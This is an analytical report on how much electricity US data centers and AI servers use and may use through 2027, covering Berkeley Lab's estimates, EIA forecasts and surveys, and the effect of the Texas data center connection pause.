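Operators disclose too little for anyone to add up their electricity use. Most large technology companies publish one company-wide total, so Amazon's could include warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, which argues for mandatory reporting, cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators. Of these, only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the company.

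Researchers therefore estimate data centers' electricity use by counting machines. The best-known US estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory. In a December 2024 study, Berkeley Lab estimated that data center use rose from 58 billion kWh in 2014 to 176 billion in 2023, when it made up 4.4% of US electricity use. The lab projected a share of 6.7% to 12% in 2028.

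The laboratory updated its estimates in June 2026. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of servers in operation from shipments of servers and chips, as estimated by the market research firms IDC and Omdia. They assume that servers with accelerators, chips that speed up AI work, run for 5 years and that other servers run for 5.7 years. They estimate that 30.9 million servers were in operation in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators.

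The next step is to estimate how much power each machine draws on average:

average power = (power when working × utilization) + (power when idle × (1 − utilization))

Utilization is the average share of a server's computing capacity in use over the year. A server with a maximum rating of 10 kilowatts might draw 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. The 8 is invented, but the 2 follows from the study's main assumption, that an idle server draws 20% of its rating. If the server answers users' requests at 20% utilization, it averages 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 kilowatts. If it trains AI models at 80% utilization, the level the study assumes for training, it averages 6.8 kilowatts.

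The model then adds the electricity used by storage and networking equipment and multiplies the sum by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.45, the national average for 2024, means cooling and power losses add 45%. Buildings for AI equipment have a much lower PUE, about 1.145. At that ratio, the server that answers requests accounts for about 32,000 kWh a year, roughly as much as three American homes use.

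Smith and colleagues give the 2024 total, annual growth rates to 2026 and a projection of 464 billion kWh for 2028. The other figures in the table are calculated from these. The lower figure for 2027 uses their long-run growth rate of 21% a year, and the higher one assumes even growth between 2026 and 2028. The shares for 2025 to 2027 use the EIA's October totals.

| Year | Data center use (billion kWh) | Share of US use | Basis |
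|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 4.4% | Berkeley Lab, December 2024 |
| 2023 | 168 | 4.2% | Smith and colleagues, revised |
| 2024 | 192 | 4.7% | Smith and colleagues |
| 2025 | 234 | 5.6% | Smith and colleagues, partly projected |
| 2026 | 302 | 7.0% | Smith and colleagues, projected |
| 2027 | 366–374 | 8.4–8.6% | Derived from their projections |

The main shipment data end in September 2025, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts that nobody has yet checked against actual use. Data centers' annual electricity use grew by about 13 billion kWh a year between 2014 and 2023, and under these forecasts it would grow by 68 billion kWh in 2026 alone. News reports can lag behind such growth. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) put data centers' current share of US electricity use at roughly 4.5%, close to the 2024 estimate but well below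 the 7% that the same study implies for 2026.

Estimates for past years agree fairly well. Smith and colleagues report that EPRI (a research institute funded largely by electric utilities), Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group estimated US data center use at about 150 to 200 billion kWh in 2023. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) mentions a separate study that estimated use by "hyperscale" data centers, the very large sites run by the biggest operators, at 82 billion kWh. That figure leaves out the smaller sites that Berkeley Lab includes, so it does not contradict the higher totals.

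The weakest inputs are the estimates of how much power servers draw when idle and how busy they are. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle AI servers may draw as much as 50% of their rated power because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A hardware designer at a large chip company supported the original assumption of 20%. In the example above, an idle draw of 50% would raise the server's average from 3.2 to 5.6 kilowatts. The experts also thought that servers answering users' requests were much less busy than the 2024 study had assumed. The update reduced the figure for 2023 mainly because it assumed these servers were less busy and lowered the estimates of chip shipments.

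Other assumptions may make the estimate too high. IDC has no separate US figure for custom AI chips, such as those Google designs, so the main scenario assigns the whole world's supply to the United States. Google rents out some of these chips in Europe and Asia. The model also does not account for any future shortage of grid power, so a chip waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection is counted as if it were running.

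All these estimates leave out cryptocurrency mining, which Reuters counts among the causes of growth. Utility Dive reported a preliminary EIA estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. Applied to total consumption in 2023, that is 24 to 92 billion kWh. The 68 billion kWh difference between those figures is as large as the growth in national consumption that the EIA forecast for 2027.

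### AI and other computing

Smith and colleagues attribute the increase since 2018 to both AI servers and continued growth in conventional servers, which run websites, databases and business software. From 2024 on, AI accounts for most of the growth. They project nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, up from about 4 million servers with accelerators in 2024, but only a small increase in conventional servers, to 29.6 million.

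AI servers would use 55% of all data center electricity in 2030, not counting their cooling. A rough estimate for 2024 assumes that the 4.2 million servers with accelerators averaged 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, which fits the power figures in the study. They would have used 37 to 55 billion kWh that year, or 19% to 29% of the data center total. On these numbers, AI servers account for about two-thirds of the growth in data center electricity use from 2024 to 2030, and more if cooling and networking are included.

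Most of this electricity goes to running AI models for users rather than training them. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use roughly 20% by 2030. These shares come from Omdia and conversations with people in the industry, and few measurements exist to check them against.

If data centers account for two-thirds of the growth in US electricity use, and AI accounts for two-thirds or more of the growth in data centers, then AI accounts for a little under half of national growth, or somewhat more if its cooling is counted. This estimate is even less certain than the data center share because it is the product of two uncertain numbers.

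### A range for the data center share

One way to estimate how much data centers add to US electricity use between 2025 and 2027 is to start with the EIA's forecast for each class of customer and estimate data centers' share of the growth. The other is to add up the electricity used by the machines in data centers.

If other commercial buildings use 1% more electricity each year, the average national growth rate from 2019 to 2025, they add about 25 billion kWh over two years. That leaves 74 billion kWh of the commercial growth for data centers, or 46% of national growth if none of the industrial growth comes from data centers. If other commercial buildings' use stays flat, data centers account for all 99 billion kWh of commercial growth, or 61% of national growth. If data centers also account for half the industrial growth, because many new Texas sites count as industrial, their total rises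 to about 120 billion kWh, or 74%.

In the main scenario of Smith and colleagues' bottom-up estimate, data centers add 132 to 140 billion kWh over the two years. The paper also has a low case, which combines all the low assumptions, and a high case, which combines all the high ones, but it gives those totals only for 2030. If growth over the two years differs from the main scenario in the same proportion as growth from 2024 to 2030, data centers add 95 to 101 billion kWh in the low case and 188 to 199 billion in the high case.

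| Method | Added by data centers, 2025–2027 (billion kWh) | Share of the 161 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial growth, other buildings up 1% a year | 74 | 46% |
| All commercial growth | 99 | 61% |
| All commercial growth and half of industrial | 120 | 74% |
| Smith and colleagues, low case | 95–101 | 59–63% |
| Smith and colleagues, main scenario | 132–140 | 82–87% |
| Smith and colleagues, high case | 188–199 | Over 100% |

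Data centers' share of the growth could exceed 100% if all other electricity use declined. But the EIA expects factories to use more, so the high case is a sign that the two forecasts disagree.

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers added 42 billion kWh to US electricity use in 2025, roughly half of the national increase of about 86 billion kWh. Commercial sales grew by the same 42 billion kWh that year, which is consistent with the estimate if other commercial buildings used about as much as before. The model and the EIA's forecast diverge after 2025. The model has data centers adding 68 billion kWh in 2026 and 64 to 72 billion in 2027, while the EIA forecasts total commercial growth of only 56 billion and 43 billion. The EIA seems to expect considerably fewer new data centers to be running in 2027 than chip shipments would suggest. Its lower forecasts may well be closer for those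 two years, because the model doesn't account for delays in connecting to the grid.

Dividing the model's data center growth by the EIA's total growth also overstates the share. If data centers grow faster than the EIA expects, total consumption will grow faster too. Suppose the EIA's 161 billion kWh increase consists of 100 billion from data centers and 61 billion from everything else. If data centers instead add 136 billion, the national increase becomes 197 billion, and their share is 69% rather than 84%.

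The ranges from the two methods overlap between about 60% and 75%, so two-thirds of the growth is a reasonable central estimate. That is about 107 billion kWh, or 12 GW of constant demand. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half their connection capacity on average, because operators need spare capacity for failures and maintenance. Constant use of 12 GW therefore implies connections of about 24 GW, so adding up the announced sizes of new data centers would greatly overestimate their electricity use.

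Smith and colleagues put the data center share much lower, at 33% of load growth from 2024 to 2030. They compare their estimate with a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC's forecast implies that all other demand will rise by 24% in six years, or 3.6% a year. In the EIA's forecast, demand outside data centers grows by about 0.7% a year if data centers account for two-thirds of the increase. Data centers account for most of the growth in the EIA's forecast partly because the agency expects other demand to grow so little.

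### Attempts to measure it

Utilities meter the electricity that large data centers use, but national statistics lack this information because utilities report their sales to the EIA by customer class rather than by individual customer. Contracts between utilities and data centers are also often confidential.

The EIA first tried to collect the data from cryptocurrency miners. It began a survey in February 2024 under an emergency authorization from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which let it skip the usual public comment period. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued because the EIA had skipped this step and, the group said, was asking for proprietary data. The EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had received, Utility Dive reported. It then planned to start again with a public notice.

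The agency was more cautious with data centers. On March 25, 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. According to *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, Virginia is the only state where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity. The agency had identified 196 companies with data centers in the pilot areas and would ask each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

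The pilots could test the questions but not produce a national total, because a company that runs 20 data centers could answer for just one of its choice. EIA administrator Tristan Abbey described the work to Reuters reporter Kearney as "a data exploration exercise" that would lead to a regular survey.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted a mandatory annual survey sooner. In a March letter published by Warren's office, they argued that the EIA already had the power to require answers. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets the agency demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". In an April 9 reply to Warren, EIA (2026) called the pilots "a necessary step" toward a nationwide mandatory survey. Abbey wrote that a second round would cover at least three more states and that he expected to complete both rounds by September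 30. The agency would then develop the mandatory survey through the normal public notice and comment process.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office presented the reply as a commitment in its press release *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). But Abbey wrote only that the agency "currently" planned to develop such a survey, and he gave no date for it.

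The EIA formally proposed the new Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News reports that it would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each spending almost nine hours a year on the form, and would publish only combined figures. It is taking comments until January 26, 2027. The notice did not say whether answering would be mandatory, and Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

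The survey's value depends heavily on whether it is mandatory. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of the companies responded when a Texas state agency asked data centers how much water they used. If the EIA got a similar response, it would have to estimate most of the national total, and the companies that answered might not be typical. The 1-megawatt threshold also excludes small server rooms, which Berkeley Lab includes, so the survey's total could be lower than the lab's even if every company responded and both totals were accurate.

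Utilities may become a second source of data. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report from Taiwan, says that on December 1 Congress passed a bipartisan affordability and jobs bill that requires the EIA to add computing loads to Form EIA-861, the annual report that utilities already file. It also says that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power markets, has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. The utilities' figures would come from meters and would not depend on data center companies' cooperation.

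The EIA plans to run its own survey in 2027, asking about 2026. The results could show whether data centers used close to the 302 billion kWh that Smith and colleagues projected. The EIA would need a second year of data to measure growth, and it could not collect that before 2028.

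## Where is demand growing, and why was the 2027 forecast cut?

The EIA expects electricity use to grow fastest in Texas, and Texas is also the main reason it lowered its national forecast for 2027. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data center connections in the state until officials had audited the projects. The EIA cut its forecast of national consumption in 2027 from 4,399 billion kWh in July to 4,349 billion in September. It has since raised the forecast to 4,370 billion, but it has also raised its figure for 2025, so the growth it expects from 2025 to 2027 is no larger than it was in September.

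### Texas, the mid-Atlantic and everywhere else

In February 2026 the EIA expected load to grow by an average of 10% a year in ERCOT and 3% a year in PJM between 2025 and 2027. ERCOT's load, a little under 500 billion kWh a year, would grow by 21% over the two years, or about 100 billion kWh. PJM's, a little over 800 billion kWh a year, would grow by 6%, or about 50 billion kWh. In January the EIA had forecast national growth of 166 billion kWh over the same period. Even allowing for line losses, the two grids would account for more than four-fifths of that growth, though they serve less than a third of the country's demand.

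Data centers and factories are increasing demand in Texas, and the state's oil and gas producers also want more power from the grid. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) describes proposals for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines that could serve both data centers and oil and gas operations. PJM has the country's densest cluster of data centers, in Northern Virginia, but it also serves many places where demand is growing slowly. Because PJM's total load is much larger than ERCOT's, the same new campus adds a smaller percentage to it.

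That arithmetic probably also explains most of the slower growth that the EIA expects in the Midwest and Southwest, where developers are building data centers too. A data center with a constant demand of 500 megawatts uses 4.4 billion kWh a year, which would add 0.7% to the load of a region that uses 600 billion kWh. If better appliances and a weak year for factories reduced all other use by 0.4%, the region's load would grow by only 0.3%. Timing also affects the forecast, because even a large data center that starts construction in 2026 and opens in late 2027 adds almost nothing to average growth between 2025 and 2027.

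Even after the cut, growth in the September edition is still concentrated around Texas. The EIA forecast that electricity sales in West South Central (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana) would rise 3.8%, from 761 billion kWh in 2026 to 790 billion in 2027, compared with 1.4% in the rest of the country. The four states account for about 18% of the nation's electricity sales but 38% of the growth forecast for 2027.

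### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027, month by month

The table follows national consumption through seven of the eleven editions that the EIA has published so far in 2026.

| Edition | 2026 (billion kWh) | 2027 (billion kWh) | Increase from 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,256 | 4,364 | 108 (2.5%) |
| May | 4,248 | 4,379 | 131 (3.1%) |
| June | 4,271 | 4,397 | 126 (3.0%) |
| July | 4,269 | 4,399 | 130 (3.0%) |
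| September | 4,270 | 4,349 | 79 (1.9%) |
| October | 4,288 | 4,356 | 68 (1.6%) |
| November | 4,306 | 4,370 | 64 (1.5%) |

In January the EIA expected electricity consumption to grow by about 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, as large data centers opened. Through the first half of the year it continued to forecast faster growth in 2027 than in 2026. In June it raised its consumption forecasts for both years. TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026) attributed this to the rapid expansion of data centers, the electrification of industry and a growing economy. By October, however, the EIA expected slower growth in 2027 than in 2026.

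The September forecast for total electricity use in 2027 was 50 billion kWh, or 1.1%, lower than July's. The forecast for 2026 barely changed, so nearly all of the cut came from expected growth in 2027, which fell by almost 40%.

Most of the cut to the 2027 forecast came from one region, West South Central. Between the August and September editions, the EIA lowered its forecast of the region's 2027 sales by 39 billion kWh, from 829 to 790 billion. It lowered its forecast of the region's 2026 sales by only 4 billion kWh. If the EIA changed nothing else in the 2027 forecast that month, its national total in the August edition would have been about 4,388 billion kWh, already 11 billion lower than in July.

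The region's expected growth in 2027 fell from 64 billion kWh to 29 billion. ERCOT accounts for roughly two-thirds of the region's electricity use. If all of the growth were in ERCOT, its load would rise in 2027 by about 13% using the August figures and about 6% using the September figures.

The EIA mentioned the Texas pause in its September overview but did not say how much of the 39 billion kWh was due to it. The timing points strongly to the pause. The August edition, released on August 11, eight days after Abbott's order, still had the higher figure, but nobody knew then how long the pause would last. ERCOT gave a timetable on August 20, two weeks before the EIA finalized its September forecast.

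### What the order covers

Abbott sent his order to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), they must verify and audit every data center in ERCOT's interconnection process before any of the projects can move forward, and must refuse to connect any project that fails to comply.

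The audit covers much more than electricity. Webb reports that developers must disclose their planned water use and cooling technology, the tax breaks they receive and who owns the project. Octus, a financial news service, reports that the governor's directives also require them to show how they can pay for their own infrastructure and how they would affect the grid.

ERCOT put two kinds of decision on hold. One concerned Batch Zero, its first attempt to study large projects as a group. It had planned to tell developers by August 7 whether they qualified and to allocate power to them by spring 2027. On the day of the order, ERCOT (2026) announced in a market notice that it would not send the qualification notices. Webb reports that as much as 200 GW from an even larger interconnection queue could qualify for Batch Zero, but that officials thought 65 GW was the most likely amount to be built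 by 2032.

The other was permission to start drawing power. In an August 20 presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) reported that it had paused approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The pause probably matters more for electricity use in 2027 than the delay to Batch Zero, because it affects sites that are finished or nearly finished. Many Batch Zero projects would not have opened before 2028 anyway.

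Data centers already running can keep operating. The order concerns connections to the grid, so developers can presumably keep building while they wait. The Texas Tribune reported that Abbott said the pause also applied to parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, because the commission's authority extends beyond ERCOT. He has no such power over Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana, the other states in the EIA's region.

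A developer that cannot connect to the grid might install its own gas turbines, and the electricity it uses would still count toward national consumption. Abbott also made installing turbines harder for part of the autumn. On September 21, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air pollution permits, to stop approving them for data center projects until ERCOT completed its review.

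### How much electricity the pause could delay

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost the projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If all of that load ran continuously for a year, it would use 436 billion kWh, more than half of the electricity the EIA expects customers in West South Central to buy in 2026.

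The EIA's cut of 39 billion kWh is equivalent to only about 4.5 GW running throughout 2027. This does not conflict with BloombergNEF's estimate, which covers projects that would open over several years, while the EIA's forecast covers only the electricity they would have used by the end of 2027. Data centers also draw, on average, about half the power their connections allow.

The regional figures give a rough idea of how long a delay the EIA assumed. In August it expected sales in West South Central to rise by 64 billion kWh between 2026 and 2027. If demand climbs steadily, each month of delay in that growth would remove about 5.3 billion kWh from 2027, so the 39 billion kWh cut is equivalent to a delay of about seven months. The order came on August 3, and regulators plan to discuss the audit on December 17, four and a half months later. A delay of that length would remove only about 24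 billion kWh.

The implied delay is even longer if the pause affects only part of the region's growth, as it surely does. If large data centers and mines in Texas account for two-thirds of the growth, the cut corresponds to a delay of about 11 months. The EIA may have assumed that the restart after the audit would be slow or that some projects would drop out. It may also have lowered its forecast for reasons unrelated to the pause, as it did for Texas in late 2025.

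The same reasoning explains why the 2026 forecast changed so little. If a 1 GW data center due to open on October 1, 2026, opens a year late, it uses about 2.2 billion kWh less in 2026 and 6.6 billion kWh less in 2027.

### The audit and the pause in December 2026

The audit has stayed roughly on schedule. On August 20, the commission approved ERCOT's requests for later deadlines, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT officials said the same day that they aimed to finish by December and that the pause could affect their next long-term load forecast and reliability assessment. ERCOT also ruled out approving any large data center to come online before the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

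In September ERCOT prepared to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026). On November 5 it told the commission that 93% of 465 projects had answered its questions about their effects on local communities. ERCOT considered this enough for a sound statistical analysis. The high response rate is unsurprising, since a project that ignores the audit can lose its place on the grid.

The pause on environmental permits has ended. During the pause, in October, two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The environmental agency said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper. In mid-November it resumed normal reviews after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to The Gilmer Mirror's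 *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

The pause on grid connections was still in place in early December. ERCOT plans to release two reports on December 10, one confirming which projects qualify for Batch Zero and the other describing how large and medium-sized data centers affect nearby communities. The commission will discuss the findings a week later. Octus reported in August that every project in the pipeline would stay on hold until then.

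Even a clean audit may not end the pause for long. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data center approvals paused until the state legislature passed new laws. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027 and can last 140 days, so a pause on those terms could last into late May or later. Abbott could let approvals resume before he leaves office in January, and Hinojosa could then try to stop them again.

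A pause until the end of May would last about ten months, but it would not necessarily lead the EIA to make another large cut to its forecast, because the September cut already allows for a delay of seven months or more. The risk to the 2027 figure would be greater if the new laws made projects smaller or more expensive, or if developers moved them to other states. Such moves might change regional figures a great deal but national consumption only a little.

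The EIA will publish its next forecast on December 8, two days before ERCOT's reports, so the January edition will be the first that can account for their findings.

### A hot summer in the 2026 figures

While the forecast for 2027 fell, the forecast for 2026 rose. Separating households from all other users shows where the change came from.

| Edition | Residential sales in 2026 (billion kWh) | All other consumption in 2026 (billion kWh) | Total (billion kWh) |
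|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,512 | 2,759 | 4,271 |
| September | 1,527 | 2,743 | 4,270 |
| October | 1,541 | 2,747 | 4,288 |

Between June and October the EIA raised its forecast of residential sales by 29 billion kWh but its forecast of total sales by only 17 billion. It must therefore have lowered its combined forecast for the other customer classes, which include data centers, by 12 billion. The higher total is not evidence that data centers were using more electricity than the EIA had expected in June, even though they were named as the main cause of the rise.

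Weather best explains the residential increase. In June the EIA expected households to buy slightly less electricity than the 1,515 billion kWh they bought in 2025, but in October it expected them to buy 1.7% more. In October the EIA also attributed higher wholesale prices in 2026 mainly to above-average summer temperatures and Winter Storm Fern. The storm struck in January, so the June forecast already included its effect on sales. EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026) reports that gas-fired plants generated a record 722 billion kWh from June through September, as heat and commercial demand raised electricity use.

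Commercial demand improved slightly late in the summer. From September to October, the EIA raised its 2026 forecast of commercial sales by 7 billion kWh, from 1,542 to 1,549 billion. It also raised its residential forecast by 14 billion and lowered its industrial forecast by 4 billion. Some of the extra commercial electricity probably also went to air conditioning, in shops and offices.

The EIA assumes near-normal weather for the months ahead, so a hot summer raises its forecast for 2026 much more than its forecast for 2027. In October it raised the 2026 forecast by 18 billion kWh and the 2027 forecast by only 7 billion, which reduced expected growth between the two years from 79 to 68 billion kWh. The EIA also raised its assumption for GDP growth in 2027 from 2.4% to 2.6%, which probably accounts for some of the 7 billion. Nothing in the October revision suggests that the EIA expected fewer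 data centers.

### A new starting point in November

The November edition raised the forecasts again, by 18 billion kWh for 2026 and 14 billion for 2027. It also raised the 2025 figure by 21 billion, from 4,195 to 4,216 billion kWh. Because that increase was larger, expected growth from 2025 to 2027 fell from 161 to 154 billion kWh.

If the EIA had known in October that 2025 consumption was 21 billion kWh higher, and had expected the same growth, it would have forecast 4,309 billion kWh for 2026 and 4,377 billion for 2027. November's forecasts are 3 billion and 7 billion kWh lower than those totals. The EIA therefore expected very slightly less growth in November than in October, even though it raised its figures for every year.

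Late survey results probably explain the new base, because the EIA estimates smaller utilities' sales until their annual reports arrive. It usually publishes the previous year's final data in October, in time for the November edition.

The EIA's November generation figures allow a partial check, because the gap between generation and consumption, which is mostly line losses, should not change much from year to year.

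| Year | Total generation (billion kWh) | Total consumption (billion kWh) | Difference (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,304 | 4,098 | 206 |
| 2025, before revision | 4,425 | 4,195 | 230 |
| 2025, after revision | 4,425 | 4,216 | 209 |
| 2026, November forecast | 4,539 | 4,306 | 233 |

The revised total for 2025 fits the 2024 pattern much better than the old one did, which is a good reason to believe it. The 2026 forecast fits less well, because generation would rise by 114 billion kWh and consumption by only 90 billion. Higher losses or lower imports could explain the difference, or the monthly sales data for 2026 may be too low, as the 2025 data seem to have been. If the data are too low, the EIA will probably raise its 2026 figure in late 2027, and growth in 2026 will be closer to the 2.6% forecast for generation than to the 2.1% now forecast for consumption.

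A month's headline figure can therefore rise because of the weather or a correction to old data, even if the outlook for data centers hasn't changed. Ordinary revisions are also large compared with the expected growth. Between May and June, the EIA raised its total for 2026 by 23 billion kWh, about a quarter of the growth it expected for the year.

Comparing each edition's 2027 forecast with its own figure for 2025 removes the effect of a changing base and most of the effect of the weather in 2026. The two-year increase was 166 billion kWh in January, 202 billion in June, 204 billion in July, 154 billion in September, 161 billion in October and 154 billion in November. The EIA raised expected growth by nearly 40 billion kWh between January and July, then cut it by 50 billion after the Texas order, leaving it a little below its January level.

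## Why do other forecasts show much faster growth?

The forecasts with the fastest growth come from utilities and grid operators, which count many data centers that developers have only proposed. In late 2025 their combined forecasts showed US electricity use growing by more than 5% a year until 2030, while the EIA's October forecast shows it growing by 1.9% a year from 2025 to 2027. Part of the gap comes from comparing unlike figures, such as peak power with annual energy, or ten years of growth with two. The rest comes from disagreement about how many data centers will open and how soon. Electricity sales so far in 2026 are much closer to the EIA's forecast than to those of the utilities and grid operators.

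### The forecasts side by side

The consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up the load forecasts that utilities and regional planners file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) found that expected five-year growth in national peak demand had risen from 24 GW in the 2022 forecasts to 166 GW in the 2025 forecasts. NERC, the reliability organization, also compiles the industry's projections. Its latest ten-year assessment, released on January 29, 2026, uses projections from mid-2025, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*.

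*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the utility-funded research institute EPRI, starts from individual data center projects and gives three scenarios that differ in how many of them open by 2030. Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast of total electricity use by the consulting firm ICF. S&P Global (2026) estimates only the growth from data centers and other large users. Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of data centers' share of US growth. The *2026 Regional Electricity Outlook* (2026), from the grid operator ISO New England, covers a slower-growing region.

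BloombergNEF's figure covers planned projects, not electricity demand. Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, reports the firm's estimate that the Texas pause could delay 49.8 GW of planned data centers, or about a fifth of the US total. That implies a national pipeline of about 250 GW.

| Forecaster | Date | Period | Quantity | Result | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
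| EIA, short-term forecast | October 2026 | 2025–2027 | Annual consumption | +161 billion kWh | 1.9% |
| Utilities and planners, added up by Wilson and colleagues | November 2025 | 2025–2030 | Summer peak | +166 GW | 3.7% |
| The same | November 2025 | 2025–2030 | Annual energy | +29% to 32% | 5.2–5.7% |
| ERCOT, in the same data | November 2025 | 2025–2030 | Summer peak | +53 GW | 10.1% |
| PJM, in the same data | November 2025 | 2025–2030 | Summer peak | +30 GW | 3.6% |
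| NERC, reported by Utility Dive | January 2026 | Ten years | Summer peak | +224 GW | 2.2% |
| EPRI | February 2026 | To 2030 | Total US load | Three scenarios | 2.0–3.6% |
| ICF, reported by Howland | June 2026 | To 2035 | Annual use | +39% | About 3.5% |
| S&P Global | April 2026 | To 2035 | Use by new large loads | +374 billion kWh | Not comparable |
| IEA, reported by Latitude Media | November 2025 | To 2030 | Data centers' share of US growth | Over 50% | Not comparable |
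| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | No end date | Planned data centers | About 250 GW | Not comparable |
| ISO New England | 2026 | 2026–2035 | Annual energy | +9% | 1.0% |

Several of these forecasts are closer to the EIA's than they first appear. NERC's 224 GW increase is nearly half of the country's average demand in 2025, but spread over ten years it is growth of 2.2% a year. EPRI's low scenario, at 2%, almost matches the EIA's forecast. S&P Global's 374 billion kWh from all new large users works out at about 37 billion a year. That is less than the 53 billion or so that data centers alone probably add each year in the EIA's forecast, based on the central estimate of their share given earlier.

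The IEA doesn't contradict the EIA either. If data centers account for more than half of US growth, their share could be around two-thirds, and a share of growth doesn't measure how fast total electricity use is growing.

The industry's forecast of annual electricity use is the outlier. Besides the total that Wilson and colleagues compiled, a comparison with NERC data by Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab implies growth of about 5% a year to 2030.

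### From gigawatts to kilowatt-hours

The conversion between peak power and annual energy depends on the load factor, the ratio of average demand to peak demand. Suppose a data center has a peak demand of 1 GW and a load factor of 80%. Over a year it uses:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7 billion kWh

The EIA's forecast increase of 161 billion kWh from 2025 to 2027 therefore equals the use of 23 such data centers. If data centers account for two-thirds of the increase, their share equals the use of about 15.

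The 80% figure is realistic for a large data center that is fully operating. Wilson and colleagues cite 82% for large data centers served by Dominion in Virginia in 2024, and 80% in the plans of Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas. But those percentages compare average demand with the customer's actual peak demand, which is usually well below the announced capacity. EPRI also warns against treating announced capacity as a near-term forecast of peak demand, because new sites take several years to fill up. If a data center announced at 1 GW averages half of that, as Berkeley Lab's estimates suggest, it uses 4.4 billion kWh a year, and the EIA's forecast increase equals the annual use of 37 such data centers.

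In October 2025, developers planned to open 16 data centers of at least 1 GW each in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW. At a load factor of 80%, they would use about 210 billion kWh a year, more than the EIA's forecast increase from all causes. But construction had started on only about half of them. If those opened on time and drew an average of half their announced capacity, they would use about 66 billion kWh a year, which is well within the EIA's forecast increase.

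Peak and energy forecasts can also grow at different rates. Nationally, average demand is now about 60% of the summer peak, a ratio called the load factor. Data centers run day and night, so they add proportionally more to annual energy than to the peak. This justifies only part of the gap between the industry's energy forecast and its slower-growing peak forecast. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the new demand would need a load factor of 96% to explain the whole gap. They suspect that some utilities assume unrealistic load factors, as high as 100%, for large customers.

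The Texas figures are even harder to explain. ERCOT's annual load would grow by 498 billion kWh between 2025 and 2030, an average of 57 GW around the clock, while its peak would grow by only 53 GW. This could happen if large users shut down during the peak or if other customers add most of their demand at other times, but it is more likely that the energy forecast is too high.

Wilson and colleagues give inconsistent figures for growth in total US electricity use to 2030, 32% and 29%. The difference of 138 billion kWh comes entirely from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for the central plains. The growth figure for SPP apparently includes a late update that its 2030 total leaves out. The lower national figure means growth of 5.2% a year instead of 5.7%. If the 166 GW of new peak demand had a load factor of 80%, the rate would be 4.9%, still two and a half times the EIA's.

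### Forecasts that end in 2027, 2030 or 2035

A developer who signs a contract for a data center in 2026 may not open it until 2028 or later, so a forecast that ends in 2027 leaves out most of the projects now being planned. If growth is slow through 2027 and much faster afterward, both the EIA and the utilities could be right.

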